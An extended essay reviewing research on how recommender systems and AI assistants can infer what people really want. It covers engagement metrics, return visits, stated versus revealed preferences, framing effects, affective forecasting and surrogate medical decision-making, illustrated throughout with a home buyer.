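The platform in this model has no advertisers and aims only to make its users happy. It goes wrong because it observes session length rather than utility, and assumes that people stay longer when they get more out of it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a third party would have the same problem. A browser plug-in that re-ranked a site's content for the user's benefit, using only her past activity, would also have to favour whatever engaged her. The same is true of an independent AI assistant that reads the home buyer's browsing history.

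The paper is theoretical and makes some generous assumptions about the user, such as that she can judge how much she will get from a visit, including how much time she will waste. A buyer who underestimated the waste would keep coming back after her utility had turned negative, so the designers wouldn't even have her departure as a late warning.

Wasted time is also the only loss in the model. But to a home buyer, wasting a few evenings matters much less than having an assistant recommend the wrong house because of what she looked at then.

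### Predicting behaviour and inferring what lies behind it

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) examines that second danger through the example of a "smart" pantry that watches what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and has been managing it by buying only small bags. The pantry correctly predicts that he will eat whatever Doritos he has, so it keeps ordering large bags, which leaves him worse off.

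They call this an inversion problem, because the pantry has to work backwards from behaviour to a mental state that nobody has measured. Sonar similarly works backwards from the return times of sound waves to distances, which is possible only because physicists know how sound travels through water. Inferring what someone wants from clicks likewise requires a choice model. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that more clicks cannot supply one.

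Expert advice has the same problem. Some studies suggest that radiologists make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A program trained to predict what radiologists will say about an X-ray learns from the judgements they make when tired as well as those they make when fresh. An assistant that learned about treatments from doctors' past decisions could pick up the same kind of error.

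It is easier to infer what people want from some behaviour than from other behaviour. *The Inversion Problem* describes an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which found that the main feed ranked posts by friends of a different race lower, even after allowing for the user's interest in the content. Yet when the researchers asked users directly, users said they valued both groups' posts about equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends did not show the same bias, and the likelier reason is that people choose friends more deliberately than they scroll. In a laboratory version of the study, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Users may have hidden a bias from the researchers, but that wouldn't explain why the two algorithms differed.

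If this carries over to housing, an assistant should learn more from the viewings a buyer books than from the listings she scrolls past.

### Return visits

One proposed remedy is to look at whether people come back. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, assume that a visit makes another visit more likely in two ways. Impulsive pull has a strong effect that fades quickly, while usefulness has an effect that lasts. In their model, the rate at which a user returns is a base rate plus a contribution from every earlier visit:

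a₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂t)

Here t is the time since that visit. The expected number of further visits prompted by its impulsive pull is a₁, and the expected number prompted by its usefulness is a₂. These two effects fade at speeds β₁ and β₂. In most of Agarwal and colleagues' simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, so after one unit of time 2% of the impulsive effect remains, compared with 37% of the useful one. They prove that, under their assumptions, the pattern of visits is enough to separate the two effects.

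Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on artificial data generated from the model itself. It recovered one simulated user's tastes from up to 1,024 sequences of 1,000 visits each, or about a million visits. Pooling data from similar users could supply some of those visits. The method could not tell the two effects apart when they faded at the same speed. Agarwal and colleagues also acknowledge that real people may keep returning to a site that isn't meeting their goals, though they cite evidence that usefulness and long-term return generally go together.

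A home buyer may well visit a site less the better it serves her, because she stops visiting once she finds a good house and keeps searching if she doesn't. A system that treated return visits as a sign of value would learn from her to recommend whatever keeps people searching. Better evidence that the site helped would be her coming back for her next purchase, perhaps ten years later, or recommending it to a friend, which the site may have no record of. Parents who have settled on a school and patients who have finished a treatment also have little reason to come back.

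Even where people do return, short tests of retention can mislead. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) simulates a change that greatly improves recommendations for half of new users and makes them slightly worse for the other half. The number of users rises for two periods, so a company that tested the change for one period would adopt it. The number stays above its old level until the seventh period, then settles permanently below it. This happens because the losses build up more slowly than the gains, among the larger group that the old system had served well.

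### Surveys and pauses

A platform can also ask people whether they are satisfied. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to find out when engagement can be trusted. If changes that lengthen sessions also raise reported satisfaction, the platform can keep using session length. If those changes lower reported satisfaction, the platform should rely less on session length.

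People may also stay longer than they meant to. In the worked example, the buyer wants to see 10 listings. If she sees 14, the four extra listings equal p/(1 − p), so p is 0.8. Designers can look for this kind of overstaying by inserting a pause. Someone who is still interested will carry on after it, while someone who was only being pulled along will tend to leave.

These methods would suit a listings site quite well, because a buyer makes many visits during a single search. They could show which parts of her browsing were impulsive and deserve less weight. But they measure whether she is happy with an evening of browsing, and she could enjoy the evening and still choose the wrong house. A survey can't establish whether she chose well until she has lived there. Training an assistant on immediate ratings has the same problem.

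### Separating temptation from enrichment

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) combines users' choices with their ratings. It gives each item an "enrichment" value, which is what the user really gets from it, and a "temptation" value, which is its immediate appeal. Both values affect what the user chooses and how they rate it afterwards, but the paper assumes that enrichment counts for more in the rating than in the choice, because people reflect more when rating.

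That assumption makes it possible to separate enrichment from temptation. Suppose a viewer's choices give enrichment a weight of one quarter and temptation three quarters, and her ratings do the reverse. If a film scores 7 by the first weighting and 5 by the second, its enrichment must be 4 and its temptation 8. The full method also estimates the weights, using many choices by many people.

Recommending the most enriching items is still not the best policy, because the user may ignore them. One of the system's three designers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. The system therefore multiplies an item's enrichment by the chance that the user will choose it, and adds the value of what she would probably do otherwise.

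In simulations of 1,000 users, with 25 rounds of random recommendations followed by 50 rounds of tailored recommendations, this method beat four simpler ones. It also beat the alternatives in a test based on real film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. That test is weaker evidence than it sounds because the dataset doesn't record what people were offered, so Anwar and colleagues had to simulate the offers. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings.

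A home buyer will never supply data from 75 rounds of purchases, but she might view a dozen houses and rate each one afterward. Comparing those ratings with her clicks would show which houses look better in photographs than in person. The comparison would still miss anything an hour's visit doesn't reveal, such as what the drive is like in November.

Anwar and colleagues' model also implies that an extra suggestion can harm someone by tempting them away from a better option. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, view extra variety more favourably because the users in their model always choose what is best for them. Most of these users like popular items, and a few love niche ones. A mildly pleased user and a delighted one produce the same engagement, so when the niche audience is small enough, a system that maximises engagement never shows niche items to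 anyone. Showing one item of each kind at first, and then adapting to what the user picks, raises average utility by 53% and reduces a patient platform's engagement by about 0.1%.

Most of that benefit does not depend on learning from repeated choices. If only the first visit counts, showing one item of each kind still raises average utility by 29%, though engagement falls by 11%. But all of the gain goes to the few users who love the niche item, and who are assumed in the model to value it enormously. Everyone else does slightly worse, because one of their two suggestions is wasted. For someone choosing a house, a wasted suggestion takes up a few minutes, and an unusual one might be the house she wants. Including an unusual house seems worthwhile unless it is the kind that looks much better on the screen than it is to live in.

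### Control in plain language

The buyer could also tell the site what to show her. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a film recommender that accepts requests in ordinary words. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, rates how well films would satisfy different requests, and a smaller, faster model learns to predict those ratings. The system then ranks films by a weighted combination of how well each one fits the request and how likely the user is to engage with it.

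Nineteen users of the film site Letterboxd tried the new system for eight minutes and spent another eight with only the usual filters for genre and decade. On seven-point scales, they rated their control at 5.4 with the new system and 4.4 without it, and their satisfaction with the recommendations at 5.7 and 4.9. The largest difference was in how easily they could express their preferences, which they rated at 6.2 with the system and 3.2 without it. They marked about the same share of films as interesting either way.

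The study was small, covered only film enthusiasts, and measured their opinions of the recommendations before they had watched the films. Still, this remedy depends less on repetition than the others considered here. A buyer can ask for "nothing more than 35 minutes from my office at eight in the morning" on her first visit, and the site can act on it at once.

Somebody has to decide how much weight a home buyer's request gets against her clicks. Carroll and colleagues gave requests nearly all the weight in their study, and suggest that a platform could let users set the balance. For a house, letting the buyer decide seems better than leaving it to the company, though it relies on her knowing what to ask for.

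### When sellers pay for the site

These remedies help only if a company wants to use them. Many property sites are free to buyers and earn their money from sellers, estate agents or advertisers. Such a site has some reason to help buyers, since sellers will not pay for long if nobody buys. But it gains little from telling a buyer that a house would be a mistake. If it charges for each enquiry, it earns more when she asks about ten houses than when she asks only about the right one. Barr and colleagues describe mortgage brokers who had a similar conflict of interest and put their own earnings ahead of their customers' interests.

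Better inference doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse. A site that could separate temptation from enrichment could show tempting listings to a buyer who was about to close the page. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave profit out of their model, but argue that people who blame profit need such a model too, because regulators cannot identify which practices to restrict without understanding how those practices affect users.

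An independent assistant avoids the conflict of interest, but the conflict still affects the data it uses. If agents paid to put large houses at the top of the page, the buyer will probably have opened more of them.

### What browsing can still show

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) examines which actions on a content platform predict that users will still be active later. Saving items and exploring a subject in depth were among the best predictors. Superficially browsing many items was often misleading after the analysis controlled for how much the platform had shown people.

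However, the outcome in that study is continued use, which is the wrong target for a home buyer. The study also found that people came back sooner after longer sessions, with a median difference of two to three hours. That could mean long sessions are useful, or it could reflect the short-lived pull that Agarwal and colleagues want to filter out.

The distinction between saving and skimming probably matters for houses too, though for a different reason. A buyer who saves a listing expects to want it again, so saving is more likely to come from her forward-looking self. Booking a viewing is even better evidence because it takes more effort. Skimming mostly shows which houses she has seen, which helps an assistant avoid repeating them and notice areas she may not know about.

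If she has saved one large house and reopened it on four evenings, the assistant has good reason to ask what she likes about it. If it's the garden or a spare room, a house 20 minutes from her office might have one too.

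## How far can people's own statements be trusted?

Suppose the assistant asks the home buyer why she keeps reopening the listing for the large house, and she says it is the garden. Her answer could mislead the assistant in three ways. She may have had no view about gardens until the assistant asked, and a different question might have brought a different answer. She may have a settled wish but be unable to describe it any better than "the garden". Or she may know what she wants and describe it well, but be wrong about how much she would enjoy a garden.

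### Preferences that form during the questioning

In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic says people often work out what they prefer only when somebody asks them, including in choices about homes and surgical treatments. He illustrates this with an old story about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the evidence on preferences mostly supports the third umpire's view.

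Much of that evidence comes from gambles. In a Las Vegas casino, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, they asked more for the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among people who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

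Someone who keeps answering like this can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose she values the long shot at 15 chips and the safer bet at 10, but prefers the safer bet when she has to choose between them. An experimenter can sell her the long shot for 15, let her swap it for the safer bet, buy that back for 10, and repeat, gaining 5 chips each time.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the evidence for preference reversals. They raised the incentives, allowed people to say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions in case people behaved oddly around psychologists. The reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated them, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Someone buying a home doesn't get that repetition or feedback.

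Slovic traces the reversals to the form of the question. Asking for a price draws attention to the amounts of money, so the large prize counts for more. When the prizes were things like a dinner for two rather than money, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. When asked to choose, people tend to pick whatever is better on the most important attribute. In one study, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

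A home buyer could contradict herself in the same way. If the assistant shows her a nearby house and a large one and asks which she prefers, she may pick the nearby one because she considers the commute most important. If it instead asks how many extra minutes of travel a fourth bedroom would be worth, she may give a number that favours the large house.

*Knowing What You Want* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1988) describes several ways questions distort the answers of people who don't yet know what they want. A question can confuse them, hint that one answer is correct, or make their views look clearer and more extreme than they are. An assistant seems most likely to cause the last of these. If it asks the buyer to rate the importance of her commute from 0 to 100, she will give a number whether or not she had one in mind, and the assistant may then treat that number as a fact about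 her.

The assistant can still learn something from her. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, hold that people build specific preferences out of more basic values. The buyer may have no fixed rate of exchange between minutes and bedrooms but still be quite sure that she wants her evenings free. Slovic and two colleagues compare people who design surveys about complex values to architects, who build something, rather than archaeologists, who uncover it. An assistant that asks a buyer about her first home also helps to form her preferences. Slovic also cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who concluded that doctors who help to construct a patient's preference must do so consciously and without dominating the patient.

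### The same treatment in two wordings

The best-known medical example comes from *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (McNeil, Pauker and colleagues, 1982). The researchers asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reprints the figures that respondents saw.

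| Out of 100 people | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after the treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

Some respondents read these numbers of survivors, while others read the matching numbers of deaths, such as 10 deaths during or soon after surgery and none during radiation. Of the 247 people who read about survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read about deaths. The wording affected experienced physicians at least as much as patients. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero feels like a bigger gain than raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%.

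Each person saw only one version, so nobody knows exactly who would have switched. If the wording pushes people in only one direction, about 26% would have changed their answer had they seen the other version, but the statement "I'd rather have surgery" was fairly reliable for most people. The respondents were also only imagining the disease. Real patients might think harder about the choice, or they might be too frightened to think it through.

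McNeil and colleagues also found that surgery was more attractive when they named the treatments, and when they gave life expectancies instead of the chances of being alive at various times. The effect of naming may not be an error, since people know things about surgery and radiation that the table leaves out. Responding to the switch from survivors to deaths is harder to defend, because the switch changes nothing about either treatment.

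Tversky and Kahneman observe that people do not spontaneously translate such figures into a common form, but an assistant can do it for them. It could tell the home buyer that the large house is 55 minutes from work, and that she would spend over nine hours a week travelling. If she gives the same answer to both descriptions, the assistant has more reason to believe her. If her answers differ, it should tell her so rather than keep whichever came last.

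### Wants that are hard to put into words

People may also have clear values but no good way to express them. Theresa Satterfield, who studied how people talk about nature, attributes this difficulty to a lack of opportunities for expression rather than a lack of values. Most surveys make it easy for people to report that a forest is economically useful but hard to explain that it is sacred to them.

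Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, measured how much people lose when they have to describe their preferences to an AI. They had 267 American adults, recruited online, each make 13 choices between two lotteries and then write instructions telling an AI how to choose for them. Participants could look back at their choices while writing, and had to spend at least a minute on it. They then made 13 new choices between similar lotteries, without knowing that Ellis and Huang would use these to test the AI. One of the decisions, by the participant or by an AI acting for them, determined a real payment, so everyone had a reason to write clearly.

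Ellis and Huang gave the original 13 choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a large language model, and the written instructions to another. The copy given the choices correctly predicted 74% of the new decisions, the copy given the instructions 71%, and a copy given no information about the person 65%.

An AI that saw only two of a person's choices did about as well as one that read the person's written instructions, provided the choices were difficult or designed to detect a common inconsistency. With two easy choices, where nearly everyone picks the same lottery, the AI reached only 68%.

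The difficulty seems to lie in people's writing rather than in language itself. Ellis and Huang had Claude write the instructions instead, based on each person's 13 choices. An AI that followed these instructions predicted 73% of the later decisions, which was not statistically different from its accuracy when given the choices themselves. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as the participants' and mentioned "expected" and "value" far more often, while people wrote about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning it. Because Claude worked from the same choices, this result shows only that written instructions can convey the information in the choices, not whether the participants had further wishes that they failed to express. The quality of the writer also mattered, since instructions by another model, GPT-5.4, did no better than the participants' own.

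Individual results varied widely around the averages. The AI with the choices did better for 46% of participants, the one with the instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Instructions did worst for people whose choices broke the standard theory of rational choice. Such a person might prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. Both chances in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first, so under the theory the preference should not change. Each such reversal went with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points for the AI with the instructions and 2.6 points for the AI with the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest these people's preferences have more parts and are therefore harder to describe.

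Participants could not tell which method worked better for them. When they had to pick one of the two AIs to act for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not significantly different from chance. Most picked the AI they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong. An assistant therefore can't determine whether to go by the home buyer's words or her browsing just by asking her.

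Not all assistants would treat her the same way, either. Ellis and Huang gave an AI both sources in cases where the two led to different predictions. Claude's prediction agreed with the written instructions 67% of the time, and GPT-5.4's did 49% of the time.

### Broad priorities and specific requests

People judge a house or a piece of advice on many qualities at once, whereas a lottery has only prizes and probabilities. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined how people's stated priorities relate to their judgements, using a public dataset called PRISM. The 1,396 participants said how much they cared about seven qualities of AI responses, such as being factual, creative or safe. They then talked to various AI models and rated 29,347 responses on a scale from 1 to 100.

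Length was the quality most strongly linked to their ratings, though the survey had never asked about it. Among answers to the same question, those one standard deviation longer were rated about 5.6 points higher. People also found longer answers more factual and informative, so someone who says she wants facts may in practice reward length.

Whether people's stated priorities matched their ratings depended on how Chen and colleagues measured the qualities. They first used features of the text, such as the number of numerals and capitalised words as a rough sign of how informative an answer was. By these measures, people who said they cared more about a quality rewarded it no more than others did. Chen and colleagues then used other participants' opinions about which models were factual, creative and so on. By this measure, people gave somewhat higher ratings to models with a reputation for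 the qualities they had said they cared about. So part of the apparent gap between what people said and what they rewarded came from poor measurement. Similarly, a buyer who says she wants a "quiet" street may mean one that its residents call quiet, which a traffic count might not capture.

Specific requests were a better guide than broad priorities to how much people valued length. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length when they later rated answers. For the home buyer, this suggests that an assistant will learn more from "no more than 35 minutes door to door" than from "convenience matters to me". But the search software found only about a fifth of such requests, so the evidence comes from the people who were most explicit.

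Personal information, including people's stated priorities, helped little in predicting which answer a particular person would prefer. A model that assumed everyone had the same tastes ranked pairs of answers correctly 65.8% of the time. Adding stated priorities did not detectably improve its accuracy, and the best of the other personal information added 0.13 percentage points. A better model of what people in general like, with no personal information, added 1.11 points. People did seem to differ in lasting ways, but most had only about six conversations, too few to work out any one person's tastes. An assistant helping someone buy a home may have even less information about that person.

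### Predicting behaviour is an incomplete test

Both studies score people's statements by how well they predict what those people do next. That test is reasonable for an assistant that will act for someone many times in small matters, but poor for advice on buying a house, because it treats whatever the person does as correct by definition.

Suppose one of Ellis and Huang's participants wrote "go for the best average payment" but kept falling for large, unlikely prizes. She would probably fall for them again in the second set of lotteries. An AI given her choices would then score higher by reproducing the mistake than an AI that followed her instructions and avoided it. The test also favours choices over words because it uses one set of lottery choices to predict a very similar set. Ellis and Huang recognise part of this difficulty. They suggest that future work examine cases where words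 and choices diverge, for example because of impatience, and note that a person's true preferences may then be unclear.

Ratings of AI responses have a similar weakness. If someone asks for accuracy but rates long answers highly, she may want to correct her ratings rather than her request.

The tasks also had low stakes. Ellis and Huang's participants earned $12 on average for 27 minutes' work, and the people in PRISM were rating answers that they would soon forget. Neither study recorded a long-term outcome comparable to living in a house three years after buying it. So the assistant can't infer from the three-point advantage for choices over instructions whether the buyer's browsing or her remark about the commute is the better guide to the home she should buy. To find out, researchers would have to collect both kinds of evidence before people bought and then follow the buyers for years,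 and they still wouldn't see how the buyers would have fared in the houses they rejected.

### Predicting how it will feel

Even a settled and well-expressed preference can depend on a wrong prediction. Psychologists who study *affective forecasting*, people's predictions of their own future feelings, find that people usually know whether an experience will be good or bad (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005). People are worse at predicting how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last. They sometimes underestimate it, as when shoppers who have just eaten don't expect to want ice cream as much as they will later in the week. More often they overestimate it, which Wilson and Gilbert call the *impact bias*.

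The home buyer already knows that a garden is pleasant and a long drive is not. To choose between the houses, she has to predict how much the garden and the drive would each affect her life, and for how many years. People predict both of these badly.

Odermatt and Stutzer (2022), in *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?*, tested such predictions by comparing how satisfied with life home buyers expected to be in five years with how satisfied they turned out to be. Stutzer also worked on the German commuting study. On average, buyers who had moved mainly to own their home overestimated the long-term gain. The error came from those with "extrinsically-oriented" goals in life. According to a news summary, OrthoAtlanta's *Happiness From Home Buying Is Often Fleeting, Study Shows*, the sample was 800 German adults, and the contrast was with people who put friends and family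 first. The purchase was not necessarily a mistake, since Odermatt and Stutzer (2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports that people who moved into a home they had bought did become more satisfied, though by less than they had predicted.

Some psychologists think that this field has exaggerated people's errors. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) attribute part of the impact bias to the questions researchers ask. They suspect that when researchers ask people how they will feel in general some time after an event, many answer how they will feel about the event itself, which they can predict quite well. The two feelings can differ a great deal, since someone may be delighted with her garden but rarely think about it. The German home buyers might have misunderstood in the same way, if they answered a question about their lives with the new house in mind.

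Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that Levine and colleagues had left out many contrary studies and misclassified or miscoded others. Levine and colleagues then made the requested corrections in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* and found the same pattern.

The disagreement is mainly about how well people predict the strength of their feelings. Levine and colleagues accept that people may overestimate how long their feelings will last, and according to the grants database Grantome's summary of Lench and Levine's later research, people also overestimate how often they will have them. For someone who will live in a house for ten years, frequency and duration probably matter more than intensity. People tend to picture the central feature of a future event and forget everything else that will occupy them, and they underestimate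 how much they will get used to things, including illness. The assistant might therefore do better to ask the buyer how often she would be in the garden in February than how happy the garden would make her.

### Values that nobody has acted on yet

Despite these faults, statements can express a value that a person has never had occasion to act on, which records of behaviour cannot. Cancer of the larynx can force a patient to choose between surgery, which may offer longer life, and radiation, which may save the voice. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) asked volunteers how they would trade length of life against keeping their voices, and estimated that about 20% would choose radiation. Their past behaviour could not have revealed this preference.

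Their earlier study, McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978), involved patients who actually had operable lung cancer. Surgery offered a better chance of surviving five years, but it carried a risk of immediate death that the patients were very reluctant to take. When the researchers took this reluctance into account, radiation looked like the better treatment for several of them, whereas a doctor who considered only five-year survival would have recommended surgery to everyone. The mortality wording in the 1982 experiment made the same risk of immediate death vivid. These patients' answers may therefore have depended partly on how the interviewers put the question, but the alternative was to ignore their attitude to that risk altogether.

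The home buyer might want a ground-floor bedroom because her father will soon be unable to manage stairs. She has never lived with him as an adult or searched for such a house, so her history doesn't show this. One sentence from her would change which houses are worth showing. She can also explain that some of her browsing doesn't reflect what she wants, because she looks at large houses for fun and wouldn't want to clean one. That might be an excuse, but the assistant can only get the explanation from her.

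### What happens when nobody asks

An assistant that distrusts what people say and has seen little of their behaviour has to guess what they want. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) collects evidence that doctors are bad at guessing what patients want. Doctors believed that 71% of patients with breast cancer would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. Doctors also thought that 96% of those considering chemotherapy would give top priority to living as long as possible, compared with 59% of patients. In a study of dementia, patients placed much less value on continuing to live with severe cognitive decline than doctors supposed.

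These comparisons treat the patients' own reports as the truth, which the framing experiments give some reason to doubt. But a change of wording moved treatment choices by 26 percentage points, while the doctors' estimate about the breast differed from the patients' reports by 64. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but wording alone is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Mulley and colleagues explain why such errors persist by imagining two women who have unnecessary surgery. Linda, who is 58, learns afterwards that she never had cancer and that somebody had mixed up the biopsy results. The hospital opens an inquiry and Linda considers suing. Susan is 78 and has heart failure as well as breast cancer. She dreads surgery but doesn't say so, and accepts her doctor's advice to have a mastectomy. Later she talks to a friend who chose hormone therapy instead, expecting to die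 of something else before the cancer troubled her. Susan realises that she would have preferred hormone therapy too, and tries to move on. Her doctor never hears about it and will probably give the next patient the same advice.

They call Susan's case a "preference misdiagnosis". They want doctors to infer what a patient would choose if she were fully informed, which is close to her considered preference. They warn doctors not to ask themselves what they would do in the patient's place, because the patient may value the risks and benefits differently.

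Asking Susan which treatment she wanted would not have been enough either, because she had not properly considered the alternatives. Mulley and colleagues regard a patient's stated preference as an opinion based on what they know at that moment. For example, 40% fewer men wanted surgery for benign prostate disease once they knew the operation could affect their sex lives. This is partly why many clinics now use decision aids, which set out the options before a patient chooses. Mulley and Elwyn had professional ties to organisations that promote or produce such tools, so they were not neutral about the remedy. But the fault they identify in unaided guessing is real, and an AI assistant could easily repeat it. If it assumed that a woman of 40 who looks at four-bedroom houses is planning a family, it would show her the catchment areas of good schools. She might never mention that the fourth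 bedroom was for her father.

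## What can be learned from people who have already chosen?

An assistant that takes a fourth bedroom as a sign of a growing family is guessing about the buyer from what it knows about other people. The guess was wrong in her case, but it is reasonable to learn from similar buyers. She will probably buy one home this decade, while thousands of people with similar jobs and budgets have already bought one. Their choices are evidence of what someone like her tends to want, and how they feel about those choices now can partly replace the corrective feedback she will never get.

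### Starting from the average

Suppose the assistant wants to know how many extra minutes of travel each way a fourth bedroom is worth to her. Among similar buyers the average is 10 minutes. She has answered one question about it, and her answer suggests 30. A *hierarchical model* treats her as one member of a group and combines the two figures:

estimate = w × (average of her answers) + (1 − w) × (group average)

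w = n / (n + s²/d²)

Here n is the number of answers she has given, s is how much one person's answers vary from question to question, and d is how much people in the group differ from one another. If s is 20 minutes and d is 10 minutes, s²/d² is 4. The table shows what happens if her answers keep averaging 30 minutes.

| Answers from her | Weight on her answers (w) | Estimate in minutes |
|---|---|---|
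| 0 | 0% | 10 |
| 1 | 20% | 14 |
| 4 | 50% | 20 |
| 12 | 75% | 25 |
| 36 | 90% | 28 |

The model has two levels, the person and the group, and in practice it also estimates the group's average and spread from everyone's data. A single answer from her gets half the weight if similar buyers vary widely (d = 20), but about 6% if they nearly all agree (d = 5).

A clear statement is less noisy evidence of what a user wants than a click, so it deserves more weight. One sentence from a user about her father should therefore outweigh the group's usual reasons for wanting a fourth bedroom.

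Pooling people's choices doesn't remove errors that the whole group shares. If photographs draw every buyer towards large houses, the group average will be wrong in the same direction as each buyer's own clicks. A model that pooled the choices of low-income parents in Charlotte-Mecklenburg who had not seen the schools' test scores would start with a low estimate of how much the next parent cares about those scores.

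Learning one person's preferences can take more questions than she wants to answer. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues generated 50 synthetic patients from the real answers of people with a history of cancer. They gave the language model GPT-4 some of each patient's treatment choices and had it predict the others. Each question offered two treatments that differed in survival, side effects on health and cost. With five answers from a patient, GPT-4 predicted 53% of the other choices correctly, barely better than chance. With ten it reached 64%, and with 28 about 70%. Someone who has just had a diagnosis may not have the patience for 28 questions. The first five might have been more useful if GPT-4 had started from what most cancer patients choose.

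### How well relatives know a patient's wishes

Doctors often have to choose a treatment for someone who is unconscious or has severe dementia. In most American states they turn to a relative, who is supposed to make the decision that the patient would have made. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review, collected the studies of how well relatives do this. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises the review's results. In 16 studies, patients said what they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and their relatives separately guessed what the patients had said. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives and 19,526 answers, the relatives guessed correctly about 68% of the time.

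Relatives whom patients had chosen to decide for them were no more accurate than the next of kin whom the law would have appointed. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy either, and several studies found that doctors were less accurate than relatives.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that uses no information about the individual. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with relatives' predictions, the two were about equally accurate, at 78.5% for the rule and 78.4% for the relatives. These scenarios were probably easier than the rest, since relatives were right only 68% of the time overall. Many of them also described the patient's chances only in words such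 as "unlikely", so Shalowitz and colleagues had to decide how to apply the rule to them.

Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, found a similar pattern among 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes about treatment rather well or very well. But 27% were wrong about whether their partner would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. They did better on life-prolonging measures for someone unlikely to recover the capacity to decide, where 81% gave the right answer. However, nearly 95% of the sample would refuse such measures, so a stranger who guessed "refuse" every time would have beaten the partners. (The comparison is a little unfair to the partners, who could also answer that they had no idea.)

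Confidence was only a weak sign of accuracy. People who said they knew their partner's treatment wishes very well got about half a question more right, out of three, than people who said they didn't. One explanation in earlier research is that relatives project their own preferences onto the patient. Similarly, if the home buyer's husband answered the assistant's questions for her, he might describe the house he wants.

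### Predicting the wishes of one patient

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed replacing the simple rule with a statistical model, the *patient preference predictor*. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a plan in which researchers would survey large numbers of people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, and about the treatments they would want in various situations. The model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would want.

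Some critics objected that predicting a patient's preferences from what other people want would not respect the patient, even if the prediction were accurate, because it would not rest on the patient's own reasons. In reply, Rid, Wendler and several others proposed a personalised version in 2024 that uses a large language model trained further on the patient's own writing and records. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues defend this version against later criticism in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), though they have not yet finished a detailed prototype.

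Another team has tested something similar. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three models trained on survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants. One used only demographic facts, another used facts likely to be in a medical record, and the third added information about personal preferences. All three were better than the participants' partners at predicting who would want resuscitation, with up to 70.6% accuracy. According to Earp and colleagues, the developers include Starke and Jox, who had earlier doubted that a personalised predictor would work soon.

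The result looks less impressive beside the base rate. In Meier and colleagues' sample, which came from the same survey, 63% wanted resuscitation, so predicting "yes" for everybody would be right about that often. The comparison is rough because the two samples differ, but it suggests that knowing about the individual improved accuracy by about seven percentage points.

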